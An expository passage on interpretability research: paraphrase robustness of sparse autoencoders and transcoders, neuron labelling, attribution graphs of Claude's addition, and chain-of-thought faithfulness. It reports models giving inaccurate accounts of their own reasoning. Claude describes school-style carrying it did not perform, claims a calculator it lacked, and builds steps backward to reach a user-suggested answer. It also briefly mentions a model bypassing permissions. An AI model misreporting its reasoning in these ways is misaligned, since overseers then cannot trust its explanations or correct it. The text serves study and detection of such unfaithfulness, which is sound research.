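All of Olah's derivatives describe tiny changes to an input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked at the larger changes that paraphrasing a sentence makes to a model's activations. They tested SAEs and transcoders for five open model families.

For each sentence, they chose an ambiguous word and paraphrased the text before it. The paraphrases ranged from replacing one word with a synonym to having a language model rewrite the sentence. They recorded the activations at the chosen word in each version and formed a box that covers the range of every coordinate. They then searched the box for the point at which the 20 most active features differed most from those for the original sentence. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The table shows the average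 over layers.

| Model | SAE, one synonym | SAE, rewritten sentence | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rewritten sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | Not tested | Not tested |

An overlap of 0.37 means that the lists share about 11 of their 20 features, and 0.13 means they share about 5. Both values come from the worst points a search could find in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces those points. A typical paraphrase would probably change fewer features.

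The overlap also doesn't show whether the replacement or the model is at fault. Ladner and Althoff report that the underlying model's next-token prediction changes for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, the features of a faithful replacement should change too.

Their second test avoids this problem by comparing the replacement with the layer at the same point. They define the gap *δ* as the largest difference in any output coordinate at any point in the box. An SAE should return its input, so they compare its output with that input. Searching for points with large differences gives a lower limit on *δ*. For an upper limit, they pass the whole box through both networks at once, allowing for the largest possible error at each step. This limit is guaranteed to hold at every point in the box, including untested ones.

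A test like this would detect the false feature in Olah's toy model. At [1,1,1,0], the gap is zero. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.1, the box includes [1,0.9,0.9,0], where the layer outputs [1,0.9,0.9,0] and the transcoder outputs [0.8,0.8,0.8,0], a gap of 0.2. But the test would accept the alternative formula for the absolute value if the box stayed between −1 and 1, because it compares only outputs.

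In GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff found a substantial gap in every layer. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which have to reproduce a computation, than for SAEs. It also grew in later layers, where they consider the SAEs and transcoders arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation. Activations may be larger in later layers, which could explain some of this growth because *δ* is an absolute difference. In an early layer, the SAE's gap was below 1, about as large as the changes they saw in the model's own activations across the box.

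They then retrained an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2, with a penalty on the size of its possible errors over the whole box. The guaranteed upper limit on the gap fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. But only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the fragility of the model itself.

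Retraining seems to reduce accuracy somewhat at the original sentence while improving stability around it. When each coordinate could change by only 0.01, retraining raised the median upper limit from 11 to 30. At 0.1, it lowered the limit from 320 to 95. The large gain was also found with an SAE, and a transcoder might not improve as much.

### Do the labels describe what features do?

Even a faithful replacement network is of little use until someone works out what its thousands of features represent. Researchers usually have another language model do this, with a method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues developed for ordinary neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 reads passages of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then uses only the description to predict the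 neuron's activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so it measures a trace match for a single neuron.

OpenAI reports that Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2 with descriptions, the vast majority of which scored poorly. It also warns that even a high-scoring description only captures a correlation. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences.

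Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences that fit each description and collected others that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples that activated a neuron fit its description. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday".

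The simulation score misses such errors because it uses only ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does, so the false description will almost always get a perfect score.

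Huang and colleagues then used interchange interventions to test whether the neurons affect the model's answers as their descriptions suggest. If a set of neurons represents years, replacing their values on "The year after 2023 is" with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing the neurons whose descriptions best matched each concept. In most tasks, swapping these neurons had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Neurons with descriptions about numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen directly for their response to the relevant words.

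Swapping all the MLP neurons had clear effects on every task, so the information passed through them. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. Some of the failures may therefore come from treating individual neurons as the units of explanation, not only from poor descriptions.

Later researchers have mostly applied the method to features instead of neurons. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million SAE features for GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAE features score much better than neurons, even when compared with only the most active neurons. These scores depend on which activations the test includes. In a different test, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how easily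 the texts that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only their strongest activations, but worse when it covered the full range.

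## Two-digit addition in Claude

Anthropic has used transcoders to reconstruct how its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tasks from arithmetic to rhyming. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from the prompt to the next word of the answer.

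### An exact copy for one prompt

The researchers build a graph in five steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for all of the model's MLPs. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They run the original model on one prompt and record where each attention head attends and how much layer normalisation rescales each vector. They then hold these values fixed.
3. At every layer and position, they subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's real output and add the difference back as a constant, called an error term.
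4. They calculate the direct effect of each active feature on each later one, which is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. With attention and normalisation held fixed, these effects simply add up. A feature that receives effects of 3, 2 and −1 has an input of 4.
5. They delete the parts that contribute little to the answer and group similar features by hand. With the default settings, this removes about nine in ten of the features and other nodes, and about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

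The third step makes the stand-in's output identical to the model's, whatever the transcoder has learned. Suppose an MLP computes *x*² and a transcoder computes 2*x*. On a prompt where *x* = 3, the outputs are 9 and 6, so the error term is 3 and the corrected output is 9. A transcoder that always outputs 0 would get an error term of 9 and also match. The outputs can differ only when something changes while the error term stays fixed. If *x* rises to 4, the MLP outputs 16 and the corrected transcoder outputs 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

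An exact output match is therefore not evidence about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues also report several checks that the transcoder could have failed, mostly on a smaller 18-layer research model.

| Check | Result | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the transcoder without error terms | Same most likely next word on 50% of test prompts | Outputs |
| Trace the answer's influences back to their origin | 61% lead to the prompt and the rest to error terms, on one example prompt | How much the features account for |
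| Disable a feature and measure its effect on later ones | Rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions, over 20 prompts | Sizes of internal effects |
| Change a feature and compare the next layer | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 | Directions of internal changes |

The first result comes from prompts chosen to be difficult, which the model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The last result gets worse with distance because errors accumulate across layers, and the predicted sizes of the changes become especially unreliable. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about twice the 11.5% for the research model.

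Interventions on features can test a graph more directly, but part of their success is automatic too. Suppose feature A excites B in the graph, B excites C, and C makes a word more likely. When the researchers suppress A, they keep attention fixed and directly set the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so B is almost certain to fall. Only the effects on C and the word test the graph. The researchers also tried several layers and usually kept the one with the largest effect. To change an answer, they often had to push features to negative values instead of switching them off. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, which seems right.

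### Two paths to 95

The graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" has two main paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit.

| Step | Size of the sum | Last digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take in one of the numbers | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Look up the pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
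| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The estimate of 92 is off by 3, but it only has to be accurate enough to choose between 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

The researchers could label addition features unusually well because they could test every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums, so they could see everything it responds to in that range. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they mislabeled the "6 plus 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5".

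The lookup step isn't an arbitrary detour. A feature's input is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, *f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), and the feature is on when this is positive. It follows that

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature would also be on for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the model's own neurons have the same limitation, so this need doesn't come from the transcoder alone. The argument doesn't show that the step has to be a table of digits.

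The intervention results mostly matched the graph. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a final 6 or a final 9, the whole last-digit path weakened, while the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact. Reversing the approximate-size features weakened the estimate instead and left the last-digit path mostly intact. Reversing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if the model still had the estimate but not the last digit.

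The evidence looked even stronger when the 6 was suppressed, because the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have led it to add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a better test on text that contains no plus sign. They noticed that the feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in some academic citations. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When they replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A label based on sums could therefore be used to predict the effect of a swap in a citation, which is hard to explain if the feature only happens to be active during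 addition.

### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Two other teams have studied addition in language models without transcoders, and their accounts sound very different. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) conclude that models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics". According to Ameisen and colleagues' summary, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe something closer to the clock, the method of adding by rotation that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks.

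Nikankin and colleagues examined four open models: two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They swapped activations between prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" to find the parts that affect the answer. In the smaller Llama model, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Faithfulness measures outputs, so this means the right answer kept 96% of its normalised score when they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. They could cut the circuit to about 200 neurons per layer in the later MLPs, roughly 1.5% of the total, and still get correct answers.

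Many of those neurons follow rules that a person can recognise. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158, and neurons that follow other rules raise it further, until 158 has the highest score. An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. But a neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it most strongly had more than 60% overlap with those the rule predicts, and the researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons. The 91% figure therefore shows that the rules are common, but it doesn't show that they describe each neuron exactly.

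Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how models represent numbers instead of with individual neurons. They found that the vectors for whole numbers have components that repeat at regular intervals as the number increases. A few directions in the activations closely track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they kept only these directions, the model retained much of its ability to add. They interpret this as several clocks running in parallel, one for each divisor, whose results reinforce one another at the right answer.

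These accounts agree more than they appear to, because a rule about last digits is already a sum of waves. For any whole number *n*, the expression

(1/10) Σ cos(2π*k*(*n* − 5)/10), with *k* running from 0 to 9,

equals 1 if *n* ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. At *n* = 95 all ten cosines are 1, and at any other last digit they cancel. A researcher who looks at single neurons may find "ends in 5", while one who looks at the whole vector finds waves that repeat every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark in fact describe their neurons as sums of waves with a threshold, and Ameisen and colleagues say that some of these neurons resemble their own features. A rule such as "near 92" doesn't repeat, but it could draw on the direction for size.

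The accounts differ on how the model gets from two numbers to their sum. In the clock account, the same rotation rule handles every pair, so 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 end up at the same place on the circle for last digits. In Claude's graph, separate lookup features handle 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, and both feed features for "ends in 5". This favours the table over the clock, but only slightly, because a transcoder can reproduce a layer by a different mechanism. Its training rewards having few active features, so it might split a smooth rotation into separate cases. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. They also found features that waves describe badly, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, so the trigonometric account is probably incomplete too.

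Nikankin and colleagues' word "bag" also doesn't quite fit Claude. They treat the rules as an unordered collection, but in Claude, rules about properties of the inputs feed into rules about properties of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suggest "graph of heuristics" instead. The other two teams studied open models, so Claude's graph may differ from their accounts because Claude adds differently. On present evidence, I would treat heuristics and waves as two descriptions of much the same representation, and the step that combines the numbers as unsettled.

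### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This method is correct, but when the researchers traced the answer 95 in that same conversation, they found the same estimate, last-digit and lookup-table features as in the shorter prompt.

As a trace, the written account matches the model's output perfectly, but the only step it shares with the reconstructed mechanism is that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason. Claude learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to add without such a guide. Claude also gave its explanation after it had finished adding, unlike Newell and Simon's subjects, who spoke while they were solving the puzzle.

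The most striking interventions don't show whether Claude carries, because the school method would give the same answers. If a model using that method treated the 6 in 36 as a 9, it would compute 39 + 59 and also answer 98. In the journal example, 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, so the school method would also give 1998. Better evidence that Claude doesn't carry is that suppressing the last-digit path left its estimate of the sum mostly unchanged, whereas in the school method the tens digit depends on the ones column.

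A swap that removes the carry would distinguish the two methods more clearly. Suppose we replace the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2. A model that carries would get a last digit of 3 with nothing to carry and answer 83, while a model that combines a last digit with an estimate near 92 should answer 93. Without such a test, we can't rule out that some carrying happens in the error terms or in the parts of the graph that the researchers deleted, though nothing they found suggests it.

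### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude gave its explanation after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer. Language models also write out steps before they answer, called a chain of thought, and these steps can affect the result because they become part of the model's input. In one of three cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared, Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64 and wrote steps that matched its graph, including computing the square root of 64. In another, it was asked for the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph for that case contained no sign of a calculation.

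In the third case, the user suggested that the final answer to a problem involving the same cosine was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph showed Claude dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the user's suggestion changed, Claude's written steps changed too and always ended at the suggested number. In the square-root problem, the same change made no difference to the final answer. This comparison is the most convincing part of the evidence because anyone can repeat it by editing the prompt, without a transcoder.

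In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the steps that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B writes during three-digit addition affect its later results. To add 435 to 111, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed one number in the text, for example turning the second 511 into 611, and checked whether the model's next result changed to match. Over 256 problems and five kinds of step, the result changed to match 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from its reasoning into its answer, it copied the altered number about half the time and gave the original sum the other half.

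The researchers then let the model continue freely after an error and labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73% of them, followed it through to a wrong answer in 3%, and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 23%. For instance, given the altered text "252 + 175 = 252 + 500", it continued with "− 325", which makes the equation correct again. In such cases the steps look like a justification for an answer the model already had.

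But a model may treat an altered step differently from an unaltered one, so altering a step may not show how the model normally uses it. Kang and colleagues repeated the swaps inside the network and found that the altered number determined the result mainly when they inserted it in layers 5 to 19. Swaps in earlier or later layers mostly left the original result unchanged. They suggest that the model uses its early layers to detect an inconsistency and then relies on other information. Late swaps may fail simply because later parts of the text have already used the original value. The failure of early swaps, however, suggests that a model might depend on its written steps in normal use and stop doing so once someone tampers with them.

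Kang and colleagues report that holding attention fixed can also shift the model onto a different causal path. This matters for Claude's addition graph because Ameisen and colleagues held attention fixed in their interventions. Their results show what the features do when the model can't redirect its attention, and the model might respond differently if it could.

Another approach is to automatically score the disagreement between written and internal steps. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces a small circuit for each sentence of a chain of thought, builds one graph from the sequence of circuits and another from the sentences, and measures the distance between them. Shen, Tan and colleagues report better detection of unfaithful reasoning than earlier methods on four datasets. However, the labels in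 these datasets come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, not from a known mechanism. The graph of the written reasoning is also built from the model's activations while it processes the sentences, so the method compares two internal representations. The score may help flag unfaithful reasoning, but a high score doesn't identify the steps the model actually took.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

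The cosine example suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system at Anthropic that applies this test on a large scale. It takes 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because of misleading parameter names, so renaming those parameters should prevent the error.

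The researchers used the measured results to test interpretability tools. A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult one of three tools that read the model's activations: an activation oracle, which answers questions about them, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words, or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predicting model, despite many attempts to make the tools more useful.

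On the coding error, one tool produced a description that helped the agent see why the parameter names mattered, but elsewhere the output missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools almost always described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could usually see in the transcript anyway, but almost never described the causal link between them. A list of what a network represents doesn't show which of those things it uses. The sorting program, for example, kept a scratch copy that it didn't use.

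Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, which are meant to supply those causal links. A graph might therefore do better, but no one has run the comparison. The behaviours they tested were also fairly simple, and anyone who can run the model can find out what an edit does without a tool. Anthropic mostly uses such tools where that is difficult, for example to support a safety report's claim that a model represented its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it represented the bypassing as illegitimate, which is again a prediction about a changed situation. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and reporting what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

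Training models to make the predictions themselves worked better. After training on thousands of these experiments, two Qwen models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answers, even though the training data contained no examples with hints. So a model can get better at predicting its own behaviour without explaining its mechanism.

### Where attribution graphs fail

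Addition suits attribution graphs unusually well because researchers can check each feature on every problem of a given size. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. According to Anthropic, understanding a single graph took a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words.

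Several of the failures follow from how the researchers build the graphs:

- **Attention.** The graph takes as given where each head attends. When Claude correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature marking text that follows "(B)", but not to whatever made the model select that option.
- **Error terms.** On a request for malware written in scrambled letters and capitals, almost everything on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.
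- **Inactive features.** A graph includes only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature staying off. Claude answers questions about well-known people partly because features for familiar names suppress others that would make it decline.
- **One prompt at a time.** Weights between features apply to every prompt, but many large ones connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues obtained a readable general circuit for addition by keeping only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. They found most other general circuits hard to understand.

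These limits date from March 2025. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. In 2026, Shen, Tan and colleagues still considered full tracing of long chains of thought too computationally demanding and traced only a few selected words in each sentence.
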